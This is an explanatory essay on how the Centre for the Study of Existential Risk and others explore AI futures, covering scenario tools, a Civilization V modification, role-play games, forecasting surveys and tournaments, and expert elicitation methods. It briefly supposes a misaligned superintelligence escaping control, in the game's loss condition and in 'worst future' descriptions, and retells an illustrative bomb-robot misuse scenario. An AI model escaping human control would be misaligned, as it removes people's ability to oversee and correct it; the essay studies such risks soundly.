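# AI futures research and scenario methods at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

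## What methods are there for exploring AI futures, and which did CSER favour?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is one of three centres in the University of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012, and its staff study risks that could end in human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Artificial intelligence (AI) is among its subjects, and some of its researchers have worked on how to think about where AI is heading when nobody can predict it reliably. Shahar Avin, an assistant research professor at CSER, has done much of this work. He wrote a doctoral thesis on how the state should allocate money to research projects and has worked as a software engineer, according to CSER's profile of him.

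A forecast is a statement of what will happen or when, usually with a probability or a date, such as a 30% chance that AI will do most office work by 2035. Foresight is the organised exploration of several possible futures to prepare for them. Its practitioners do not claim to know which future will happen, and they work largely with scenarios. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible course of events, chosen because it is plausible and instructive, even if it is not the most likely.

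Governments use both forecasting and foresight. The OECD says in *Strategic foresight* that foresight "is not about predicting a single future". Britain's Government Office for Science assembled the twelve exploratory tools of its *Futures Toolkit* because forecasting from past trends assumes that the world will stay broadly as it is. This is a fair criticism of extrapolating trends but a weaker one of forecasting in general, because a forecaster can assign a probability to a sudden break. A sharper difference is that forecasters can be judged by comparing a series of their forecasts with what happened. No event can refute a scenario whose author never said it would happen, so anyone who recommends foresight needs another way to tell good work from bad.

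### Avin's nine tools

Avin published his survey of the field, *Exploring artificial intelligence futures*, in January 2019. SJ Beard and Tom Hobson reprinted it in an anthology with a new list of highlights (Avin 2024). Avin begins by conceding that no tool reliably predicts the future of AI. He writes that several can still widen the range of futures people have considered, so that fewer developments surprise them, and give them a common language for discussing which futures to aim for or avoid. A person can learn to consider more futures alone, by reading a good book, but a common language involves other people. For example, an engineer and a minister who have to make a decision together must first agree on what "advanced AI" means.

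Avin also warns against considering only the best and worst futures, a habit that the biologist Drew Endy called "the half pipe of doom", after the U-shaped skateboarding ramp. In the best futures, machines that serve human interests abolish disease and ageing. In the worst, a ruthless few hold power permanently with robot armies and personalised propaganda, or a superintelligent system that is not aligned with human interests makes the planet uninhabitable. Avin does not argue that these outcomes are impossible, but he objects that they draw all the attention away from the many varied futures between them.

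He then sorts the ways of exploring that space into nine tools.

| Tool | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Isaac Asimov's *Robot* series, the *Terminator* films | Unrestrained imagination, fairly open to newcomers | Lack of realism, pull towards extremes |
| Single-discipline studies | *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom | Depth of fact and argument | Poor predictions, hard to combine across disciplines |
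| Surveys | A 2017 poll of AI researchers on when AI will exceed human performance | Snapshot of current beliefs | Poor predictions, frequent misunderstanding of questions |
| Interdisciplinary studies | Stanford's 100-year study of AI | Rounded view, direct contact with policymakers | Groupthink, scope easily too narrow or too broad |
| Evidence synthesis | A 2018 British review of AI's effect on work | Wide evidence base, prepared with policy in mind | Slow and laborious while the evidence keeps changing |
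| Extrapolation (extending a measured trend) | Measurements of the computing power that AI systems use | Figures that few people contest | Trends bend, feed back on themselves or break |
| Participatory workshops | UK workshops on self-driving cars | Experts and public together, which lends legitimacy | Costly, hard to get busy people to commit |
| Interactive fiction | The video game *Universal Paperclips* | Players act and can try alternatives | Fiction's faults, plus small budgets |
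| Role-play | The hobby game *Revolt of the Machines* | People with a stake explore a future jointly | Depends on the players' knowledge and the facilitator's skill |

Avin's recommendation relies heavily on another column in his table, which records how much of each tool already existed. He called fiction "overly abundant", but he found few role-plays, and no participatory workshops on long-term AI.

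### Fiction

Most people get their picture of future AI from novels, films and television. Avin values fiction for its range and the ethical questions it raises, but thinks it can also do harm, because a popular story can fix an implausible future in the public mind and crowd out more careful accounts. He gives four reasons why fiction is a poor guide to AI's future.

Writers have to entertain because, as he puts it, they need to eat and pay rent, and their income depends on their popularity, especially in expensive films. A good story might happen to be a useful guide too, but the need to entertain usually makes stories less useful, because complexity tires audiences and extremes attract them.

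There is also pressure to give AI a body, because a robot is easier to film than an algorithm. News editors reinforce this image by illustrating articles about software with pictures of androids. As a result, audiences overlook AI that has no human form, such as computer networks, swarms and systems of many interacting parts. Avin defines AI by what it does, and compares it to an artificial heart, which does a heart's work without resembling one. By that definition androids are mostly a distraction, though he accepts that there are good arguments for a link between form and behaviour.

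The third problem is a lack of diversity, though he credits science fiction with giving an outlet to writers whom other genres marginalised. Some readers have resisted these writers, for instance in campaigns over the Hugo Awards, and attention goes overwhelmingly to the few most popular works, so little of the genre's variety reaches the public.

The last limitation is accountability. Fiction writers hear from buyers and critics, but neither group usually asks whether a story prepared anyone for the future. Avin concedes that the harm may be small, since experts who set out to provide guidance also "tend to fare quite poorly". This concession is more important than he acknowledges. If experts predict badly despite having reviewers and reputations, then that kind of accountability does not make predictions accurate, and an expert's book differs from a novel in the arguments and evidence that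 a reader can check.

### Games

In interactive fiction, the audience makes some of the choices. *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that Frank Lantz released in 2017, lets the player act out a thought experiment about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system, however intelligent, can pursue almost any goal, including a foolish one. The player's goal is to make paperclips, and pursuing it competently, step by step, gives a feel for the thesis that a definition does not. However, the game presents a single argument, and Lantz decided its conclusion in advance.

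CSER made its own game by modifying *Civilization V*, a strategy game in which players lead rival nations from antiquity to the space age. Avin managed the project, and the developer Shai Shapira built the game. Avin told MIT Technology Review, in *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat*, that the team wanted to test its concepts in a "restricted yet rich world simulator" and to see how players would respond. The game was also a form of public outreach.

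A reviewer described the rules in Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod*. To win through science, a player must collect enough AI research points, which certain buildings produce, instead of launching a spaceship as in the ordinary game. The first nation to complete its research wins outright. Every research centre also raises a single risk counter that all the nations share, and if it reaches 800, a superintelligence escapes control and everybody loses. Safety centres slow the counter, but the technology for them arrives well after AI research does. Military AI gives its owner an advantage in war but adds a good deal to the risk.

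These rules encode a familiar problem in economics, a private gain with a shared cost. Two people who played by them had opposite experiences. In an interview quoted by Gizmodo, Avin said he was surprised that a player caught between two aggressive civilisations has trouble managing AI risk because the resources go on fighting. The Rock Paper Shotgun reviewer was not tempted by military AI, being far ahead of the neighbouring nations, and waited for safety centres to become available. Together, the two games suggest that the pressure to cut corners depends on how close the rivals are. Neither player set out to show this. A good simulator is useful because its rules can produce consequences that its designers had not thought about, but playing it cannot establish whether the real world has the same rules.

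The game is plainly unrealistic in one respect. Its counter shows players exactly how near they are to catastrophe, and the reviewer objected that much of the actual danger comes from nobody knowing this. The designers had a reason, since few people would enjoy a long game that might end without warning. But Avin's first complaint about fiction applies here too, because the need to entertain made the model less accurate where accuracy mattered most. The reviewer also almost missed the explanations of why AI might be dangerous, which were in an in-game encyclopedia. Mike Cook, who built a game-designing AI called Angelina, was harsher and wrote that the project felt like "a branding activity for the lab". Cook's point about motive has some force, because a centre that studies extinction benefits when people talk about extinction, but the centre's motive does not determine whether the model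 is any good.

### One question, several tools

What would happen if two rival governments were each close to building an AI far more capable than any before it, and each knew roughly how close the other was?

A survey of experts would produce a range of dates and the proportion who expect the result to be good or bad. The answers would not include reasons, and they could all be wrong in the same way. Avin points out that they are still useful because beliefs that are common now may shape what people do later. If advisers on each side think the other is a year from success, they will act on that belief whether or not it is true.

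A researcher extrapolating trends would plot the computing power or test scores of each country's best systems and say whether the gap was closing. This is useful for checking whether the supposition is realistic, but it doesn't indicate how the government that is behind will respond.

Specialists would each cover one part of the question. A risk analyst could map how a hurried project might lead to disaster, an economist could estimate what the winner stands to gain, and a philosopher could ask what such a system would want. The reader would have to combine these parts. An official evidence review might not address the question at all, because according to Avin such reviews tend to avoid areas of high uncertainty or disagreement, and because a national committee has little influence over a problem between two states. A film-maker would gladly address it, but would be tempted to end the story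 with a war or a rescue.

The *Civilization* modification provides a mechanism in which rivals who are close together and afraid of each other spend on arms what they might have spent on safety.

Role-play produces a different kind of result. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) includes the final state of one session, in which three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. In that final state, set in 2035, unemployment stood at 17.1%, though a universal basic income and other social services kept most people content. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. Several sources had confirmed to the *New York Times* that someone had built artificial general intelligence, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

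The facilitator, who runs the session and decides what follows from the players' actions, determined the technological progress, so none of these numbers is evidence about 2035. The game put the players in a situation that none of the other tools would have produced in that form. A machine already exists, insiders disagree by fifty percentage points about whether it is safe, and each president has to act while the others watch. A survey designer could have asked about this situation only after somebody had imagined it. One session produces only one story. The team later built a more structured game, Intelligence Rising, and in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns across 43 sessions of it, including the destabilising effect of races.

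### The balanced portfolio

Avin concludes that no tool is strictly better than all others. Tools that examine evidence in depth can handle only some questions and exclude most people, while those that include many perspectives lose detail or require a lot of time and facilitation. He therefore proposes looking at all the existing visions of the future together, rather than judging each one separately, to see which ones dominate without good reason and which tools people neglect. In 2019 he thought "data-driven, realistic, integrative, and participatory scenario role-plays" were getting too little attention.

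He does not define the four adjectives, but the rest of his survey makes their meaning fairly clear. A data-driven and realistic game starts from the actual state of AI and of the organisations that build it, which the hobby games did not attempt. An integrative game uses material from the other tools, so a survey might set the pace of progress and an economist's study the effects on jobs. Participation means that experts and the people AI will affect work out the story together. This reflects a political argument that developers, policymakers and the public deal with one another partly through the stories about AI that each group has access to, so it matters who gets to write them.

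The argument for using a portfolio of methods is stronger than the argument for role-play in particular, which has more gaps. The methods have different weaknesses, as the two-state question shows, and someone who used only one would not notice what it left out.

It depends on the claim that role-play was scarce, which is where the survey's method is weakest. Avin acknowledges that his examples are "strongly biased by my regional, linguistic and disciplinary familiarity and preferences". This bias matters little for a classification, since one good example shows that a category exists, but it seriously weakens a claim that examples are few or absent. He would not have known about an exercise held in Mandarin or behind closed doors in a defence ministry.

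Avin also had a personal stake in role-play. According to Avin and colleagues, his role-play project had been through two years of development and more than 30 events by February 2020, so he was very probably already running such games when the survey came out. That experience gave him direct knowledge of what the games could do, but also a reason to think well of them, and the survey's passage on role-play does not mention the project.

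Integration has a drawback that he doesn't discuss. A game that takes its pace of progress from a survey also inherits the survey's mistakes, and players may find those mistakes more convincing after an afternoon of play than if they had read them in a report.

The largest gap in the case for role-play is the lack of any measure of whether it works. The survey criticises single-discipline studies and expert polls for poor predictive power, but does not rate role-play on prediction. Even if its purpose is instead to reduce surprise and build a common language, Avin offers no test of whether it does either. Researchers could ask participants before and after a session which developments they have considered, check some years later which events surprised them, and compare them with people who had spent the same afternoon reading a good report. Without such a test, the recommendation is a reasonable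 bet on a neglected method, but a poor reason to give up forecasts, whose record people can at least check.

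## Why not rely on numerical forecasts alone?

The dates on many AI forecasts had passed by the end of 2026, so the objections that Avin and others at CSER raised against such forecasts can be compared with what happened. Forecasters had answers to most of the objections, and some have held up well.

### Surveys and shared mistakes

Most surveys of AI experts use simple aggregation, in which researchers question many people separately and report the mean or median answer. Avin criticised such surveys because they leave out the reasons behind the answers and because respondents may share the same errors.

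Survey designers can ask forecasters for the missing reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for instance, includes an analysis of the panellists' reasoning along with the numbers.

Errors that forecasters share are harder to remove than individual ones. Katja Grace and colleagues wrote in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that combining many predictions can improve greatly on the prediction of one person picked at random. This works if people make their mistakes independently. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they have all read the same papers and talked to each other about them, the majority may do little better than any one of them. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) pointed out in *An Analysis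 and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that people often fill in these surveys at conferences, and that many technical communities are so close-knit that even anonymous answers from home may not be independent.

### Trends that bend

Someone who extrapolates a measured trend relies less on opinion, but Avin warned that non-linearity, feedback and discontinuity can all spoil the result.

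*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews AI forecasts, including Benjamin Todd's own. Todd had not fully appreciated the non-linearity of test scores that grow by a constant factor, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Feedback occurs when a trend alters its own speed, for example when AI systems help researchers build the next ones, or when an accident leads to regulation that slows development. A discontinuity is a jump that earlier data would not have suggested.

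Grace and colleagues accepted that nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, but replied that progress over longer periods has been "impressively regular" in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, and that AI performance in areas such as game-playing and computer vision showed similar regularity. They also cited a long study of political predictions in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation, so a forecaster who rejects a trend may replace it with something less accurate. This is a good answer to a general distrust of trends but a weaker one to the objection about feedback, because a trend measured before AI contributed much to AI research cannot show how fast progress will be once it does.

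### What performance scores leave out

Forecasters usually extrapolate a performance score, such as an error rate or a rating in a game. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, argued that these scores ignore what a system consumes, including data, expert knowledge, computing, human oversight and development time. In the simplest case, they write a system's value to a user as

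U = B(ψ) − Σ C(r),

where B(ψ) is the benefit from its performance ψ and the sum adds up the cost C of each resource r. Two systems with the same score can therefore differ greatly in value.

Users also give different weight to the resources a system needs, so the paper compares systems using a Pareto surface. A system is on this surface if every system that beats it in one respect is worse in another. When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plotted the results of 22 papers on recognising handwritten digits against power consumption, most of the systems were not on the surface, because another system was at least as accurate and used no more power.

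The number of users also affects the cost. If a speech recogniser costs £1 million to build and £10 to adapt to each user, the cost per user is £1,010 with a thousand users and £11 with a million. So a forecast that AI will be able to do a job by some date may mean very different things, depending on whether the forecaster means at a reasonable cost or at any cost.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wanted to keep benchmarks and asked for "more and better measurement". A careful forecaster can also include costs in the question, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its 2026 panel. In that panel, a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

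### Ten ways to put a probability on disaster

Even a reliable forecast of when advanced AI will arrive would leave open how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. In their review, first published in 2020, Beard and colleagues examined 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard and evaluated ten methods of producing such figures. They rated each method from very low to high on four criteria: rigour (how well it uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles and reports what is unknown), accessibility (whether a small research group could carry it out) and utility (whether the results are credible and useful to policymakers).

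| Method | How it works | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual opinion | One person gives an estimate | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey | Researchers average many separate answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault tree | An analyst works back from a disaster to its possible causes and combines their probabilities | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
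| Prediction market | People trade on an outcome, and the price indicates its probability | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Researchers train experts, question them more carefully or let them revise their answers | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Prediction markets have a particular problem with extinction, because nobody who bet on it correctly would be alive to collect. Enhanced solicitation was rated higher than surveys on every criterion except accessibility, and the paper recommended it for AI in particular. The ratings are informal and reflect the judgement of a few people, so a one-step difference should not carry much weight.

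Of the 66 sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, and every source on AI did. Relying on opinion is unavoidable for an event that has never happened, and a subjective probability can still be useful if it comes with reasons that others can challenge. A formal model does not necessarily remove the subjectivity. Two groups of scientists estimated the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic, and both used a simple model that combines the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance of a biosecurity failure. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

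Quoting only one of those figures misleads people. But because both groups used the same model, the entire gap must come from their inputs, so a critic knows to examine those. If one group had written "unlikely" and the other "very unlikely", readers might have thought the groups almost agreed.

### The median problem

Surveys also have an arithmetical pitfall, which Beard and colleagues describe. As an invented example, suppose three experts each estimate the chance that someone builds superintelligence and the chance that humanity goes extinct if someone does. Multiplying each expert's two answers gives that expert's overall estimate of the chance of extinction from superintelligence.

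| Expert | Superintelligence | Extinction, given superintelligence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Someone who saw only the two published medians would multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and report a risk of 0.25. The median of the experts' own conclusions is 0.09, little more than a third of that. The two means also multiply to 0.25, but the mean of the last column is about 0.14. The results differ here because the experts who think superintelligence likely also think it fairly safe. Researchers can avoid this discrepancy by multiplying each expert's answers before combining them, but readers of a summary usually don't have the individual answers.

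### Better numbers, and when to use them

Beard and colleagues did not conclude that researchers should stop using numbers. Someone who divides a budget between pandemics and AI, or considers a technology that reduces one risk and increases another, has to compare the sizes of the risks, which scenarios alone do not provide. They complained that researchers kept repeating poor estimates when better ones existed and often left out their reasoning and uncertainty, mainly to protect their reputations. They recommended following the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, which states separately how likely something is and how confident it is in that judgement. Readers could then tell a 10% estimate based on a hurried guess from one based on a well-tested model.

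Seth Baum, the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He agreed that many decisions could depend on these figures, but wanted more attention to severity, which the review had deliberately set aside. He split the probability of an existential catastrophe into the chance that an event such as a nuclear war happens and the chance that, if it does, it causes at least as much harm as the collapse of civilisation. If the first chance is 10% and the second is 5%, the probability of existential catastrophe is 0.5%. Answers to a survey question about "an AI disaster" will mix up the two chances if the question doesn't specify how bad the disaster has to be.

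Baum also found that the easier methods generally give poorer results, so better analysis takes more effort. In reply, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted this trade-off in *Existential Risk Assessment* but argued that the field could easily improve on both ease and quality. These positions are compatible because the trade-off applies only to studies on the Pareto surface, a term Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used for AI systems, where quality cannot improve without more effort. Many studies are far from that surface and could be improved with almost no extra effort, for example by writing down their assumptions.

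Baum also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability. If a safeguard is cheap enough to be worth having whether the risk is one in ten or one in a thousand, refining the estimate is wasted work. Beard and colleagues replied that the right kind of claim depends on the context, which largely concedes the point. The case for numbers is therefore strongest when people must choose between priorities.

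### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes the probabilities each group had given to AI achievements that later occurred.

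| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A 10% forecast is not wrong just because the event happens. Judging calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, takes many questions, and four questions about one technology are hardly four separate tests. But forecasters had made the same error before. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023, and the actual results fell in "the far right tail" of what AI experts and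 superforecasters had predicted. The participants in the 2022 tournament also expected far more progress than occurred in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap green hydrogen, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. This record fits Avin's worry about shared error.

Grace and colleagues' defence of aggregation also holds, within limits. Over the 38 questions as a whole, median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones. Averaging removed individual mistakes but could not remove mistakes that most participants shared.

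Individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and the median forecasts did not clearly beat it either. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that did not occur and quantities that change slowly. Because the comparison also covers subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, it does not show that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad result.

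Participants' accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Good short-term forecasters may still be better at judging the distant future, but they disagree about it, so their record does not help anyone choose between high and low estimates of extinction risk.

### The record up to late 2026

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd's own early forecasts were too slow largely because they fell halfway between the older trend and a faster one that began in 2024, and progress followed the faster one. Extrapolating from the right period would have worked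 well, but choosing that period required judgement. Forecasts that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment were correct, which supports the warning by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues that performance is a poor measure of wider value.

One of the most accurate predictions that Todd examined was *AI 2027*, a detailed story by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the story. But *AI 2027* was a forecast in narrative form, because it described the course of events its authors thought most likely. Its success is therefore little evidence about scenarios that are not presented as the most likely.

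The same group's later work illustrates the problem of feedback. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of this below 4%. They had included feedback in the model but misjudged its strength. METR's figure is uncertain, and its researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical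 rate.

Numerical forecasts of events a few months away are becoming cheap. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in which ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best AI bots, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. A bigger crowd doesn't always help, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. The tie weakens Baum's link between quality and cost, at least for short-term questions. Distant questions are still difficult, and Beard and colleagues noted that even superforecasters become much less accurate more than twelve months ahead.

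Two forecasts from 2026 with dates more than twenty years apart answer different questions. In November, Lifland and colleagues said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They meant a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was asked about a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit. The panellists also had to predict whether most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

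The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did arrive, a median date of 2050. The median superforecaster's date was 2047. An expert who gave exactly those two answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, which is 40%, not 50%. The panel's overall view could be different again, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

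The definitions do not account for the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, while the panel gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming that it would come this century. The panellists answered before METR published its estimate, and some may have changed their minds since. One of their shorter-term forecasts already looked too low before the survey closed. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

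## How can judgement be gathered better than by a simple survey?

A simple survey takes an expert's first answer as final, even if the expert misread the question or lacked a fact that a colleague could have supplied. Expert elicitation is a structured way to gather experts' judgements, their reasons and how uncertain they are, and many versions let experts correct such mistakes. In the CSER working paper *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) called for researchers to use expert elicitation more.

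### The Delphi technique

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. A moderator sends the same questions to all members of a panel, who answer separately. The moderator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and anyone with an extreme answer has to justify it. The panel answers again, and there may be further rounds.

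Suppose a moderator asks five experts to estimate the chance that a fault in an AI system will cause an accident that kills at least 100 people by 2035.

| Expert | Round 1 | Round 2 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 8% | Had thought only of robots, and not of software in hospitals and aircraft |
| B | 5% | 8% | Learned of several near misses from another expert's comments |
| C | 10% | 12% | Also learned of the near misses |
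| D | 20% | 15% | None given |
| E | 60% | 25% | Had counted every accident in which AI played any part |

The median rises from 10% to 12%, the mean falls from 19.4% to 13.6%, and the gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 58 percentage points to 17. Much of this is real improvement, because A had overlooked something and E had answered a different question. D's change is more doubtful. Beard and colleagues warn that some panellists adjust their answers to avoid spoiling an agreement, and anonymity does not prevent this, since D can still see the others' answers. Someone who saw only the second round might attribute the narrower range entirely to knowledge when part of it came from politeness. Publishing both rounds, with the reasons for each change, would let readers judge for themselves.

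Discussion can also polarise people. Beard and colleagues describe groups whose members move towards the most extreme views expressed, often along political or disciplinary lines. A panel of AI safety researchers and sceptics could easily split this way.

### Discussion without consensus

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run an IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) elicitation. The organisers do not ask the panel to agree. The guide is mainly for conservation scientists, but Bonnie Wintle, who co-wrote it, was also affiliated with CSER.

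In the first stage, the experts investigate a question and privately give the lowest plausible answer, then the highest, then their best guess. The order matters because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. If the answer is a quantity, they also say how sure they are that the truth lies within their range, and the analyst converts all the ranges to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10 and they are 60% sure that the truth lies between 4 and 22. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies each distance from the best guess by 80/60, which gives 2 to 26.

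The experts then see everyone's answers on a graph, under code names, and discuss them. The moderator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true figure so high or so low. This makes it harder for the panel to avoid discussing its disagreements. Afterwards everyone makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these second estimates.

In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their initial best guesses averaged 10.16. After a discussion, three of them changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

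An ordinary survey that reported the median would also have come fairly close, because all the experts except one had put the density at 0.5 or lower in the first round. The advantage of discussion is that it can show whether the outlier has made a mistake or knows something the others don't. A median ignores a lone expert in both cases, which is a serious drawback when the subject is a rare catastrophe that most people have not thought about.

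Better evidence than this one question comes from *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), which found that pooled answers almost always beat individual ones and that the second round improved both. The case study concerned natural resources, so the findings apply more to questions with measurable answers than to the distant future of AI.

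A small research group can run the procedure entirely by email and telephone. Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants, since groups gain little accuracy beyond about 12. Preparation takes between two weeks and four months, and the elicitation takes another two to six weeks. A survey is quicker, but a designer who skips the preparation will probably ask worse questions.

### Why not give the best experts more weight?

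Roger Cooke's method starts with test questions whose answers the organisers know or can soon find out. Experts who do well on the test get more weight in the final average. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an event at 10% and another at 40%. A plain average gives 25%. If the first expert gets a weight of 0.8 based on the test and the second gets 0.2, the weighted average is 16%. According to Beard and colleagues, several studies have found this kind of weighting more accurate than simple aggregation.

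Weighting people's judgements by their past accuracy is hard to justify for unprecedented events, because nobody has a record of predicting them. Organisers could test AI experts on next year's benchmark scores, but they would have to assume that people who predict those well are also good at judging the chance of extinction. If short-term accuracy is generally as unrelated to views on long-term risk as it was in the 2022 tournament, weighting by accuracy would on average barely change the group's long-term estimate, but would make it depend on fewer people.

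Other ways of deciding which experts to favour are no better. Experts can rate one another, but Beard and colleagues think such ratings mean little for existential risk. Organisers can also favour experts who give consistent answers when asked again. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall tested this by asking experts about future sea-level rise twice, two years apart. But an expert whose answer changes may have been guessing the first time or may have learned something since. An AI expert who gave the same dates in 2024 and 2026 would have had to disregard a good deal of evidence.

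Hemming and colleagues still consider test questions the best available check when nobody can verify answers to the real questions. One modest use would be to identify badly overconfident experts and train them before the elicitation. Beard and colleagues report that most people can reliably estimate their own uncertainty after a few hours of training.

### Experts who reject the question

Some experts refuse to give a number. David Manheim met this problem in an unpublished study, described by Beard and colleagues, when he asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many were not used to thinking in probabilities and disputed that such a disease could ever occur.

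Manheim first pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, and challenged the specialists to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not be. He then asked them what properties a disease would need in order to kill that many people. Working through this scenario produced useful information and a reasonable degree of consensus. Only one specialist still called the event impossible, but now gave the reason that public health authorities would always respond well enough to stop it.

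That reason is much more useful than the original refusal, because other people can check it against past epidemics. The exercise also shows how foresight can improve a forecast, since the specialists did not have to believe in the scenario to learn from it. But an interviewer who keeps challenging people until they stop answering "impossible" may be leading them, and a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is. It would be fairer to press experts who give very high estimates equally hard, by asking them to work through how the world might avoid the disaster. The specialists refused to let Manheim quote them because they thought even discussing such events could damage their reputations, so a survey under their own names would probably have missed what they knew.

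### Elicitation applied to AI

CSER's best-known group exercise on AI was less formal. In February 2017, Avin chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford with Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how people might deliberately misuse AI. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and then small groups discussed possible attacks, followed by possible defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and achievable. The organisers drafted a report, sent it to the participants and other experts for comment, and published it as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Four of its 26 authors worked at CSER.

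The report contains several short scenarios. In one, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb joins the identical robots that clean a government ministry in Berlin. It sweeps corridors until it recognises the finance minister, then approaches and explodes. Investigators trace it to a shop in Potsdam, where the buyer paid in cash. Brundage and colleagues wrote that the scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might not be technically possible within five years. They used the scenarios to illustrate general claims, such as that AI would make attackers harder to identify. A reader who doubts the claim can look for weak steps in the story, for example by asking whether a ministry would fail to notice an extra robot.

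The workshop also shows how much the results depend on who takes part and who sets the agenda. The 36 listed participants came from universities, AI companies, think tanks, charities and investment, and none listed a police force or government department as their affiliation. Some of them thought the concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. The report notes this view but does not examine it, or the danger that competing developers might neglect safety, because its authors had limited it to deliberate misuse. The narrow scope made the work manageable, but it means the report is not a ranking of AI's dangers.

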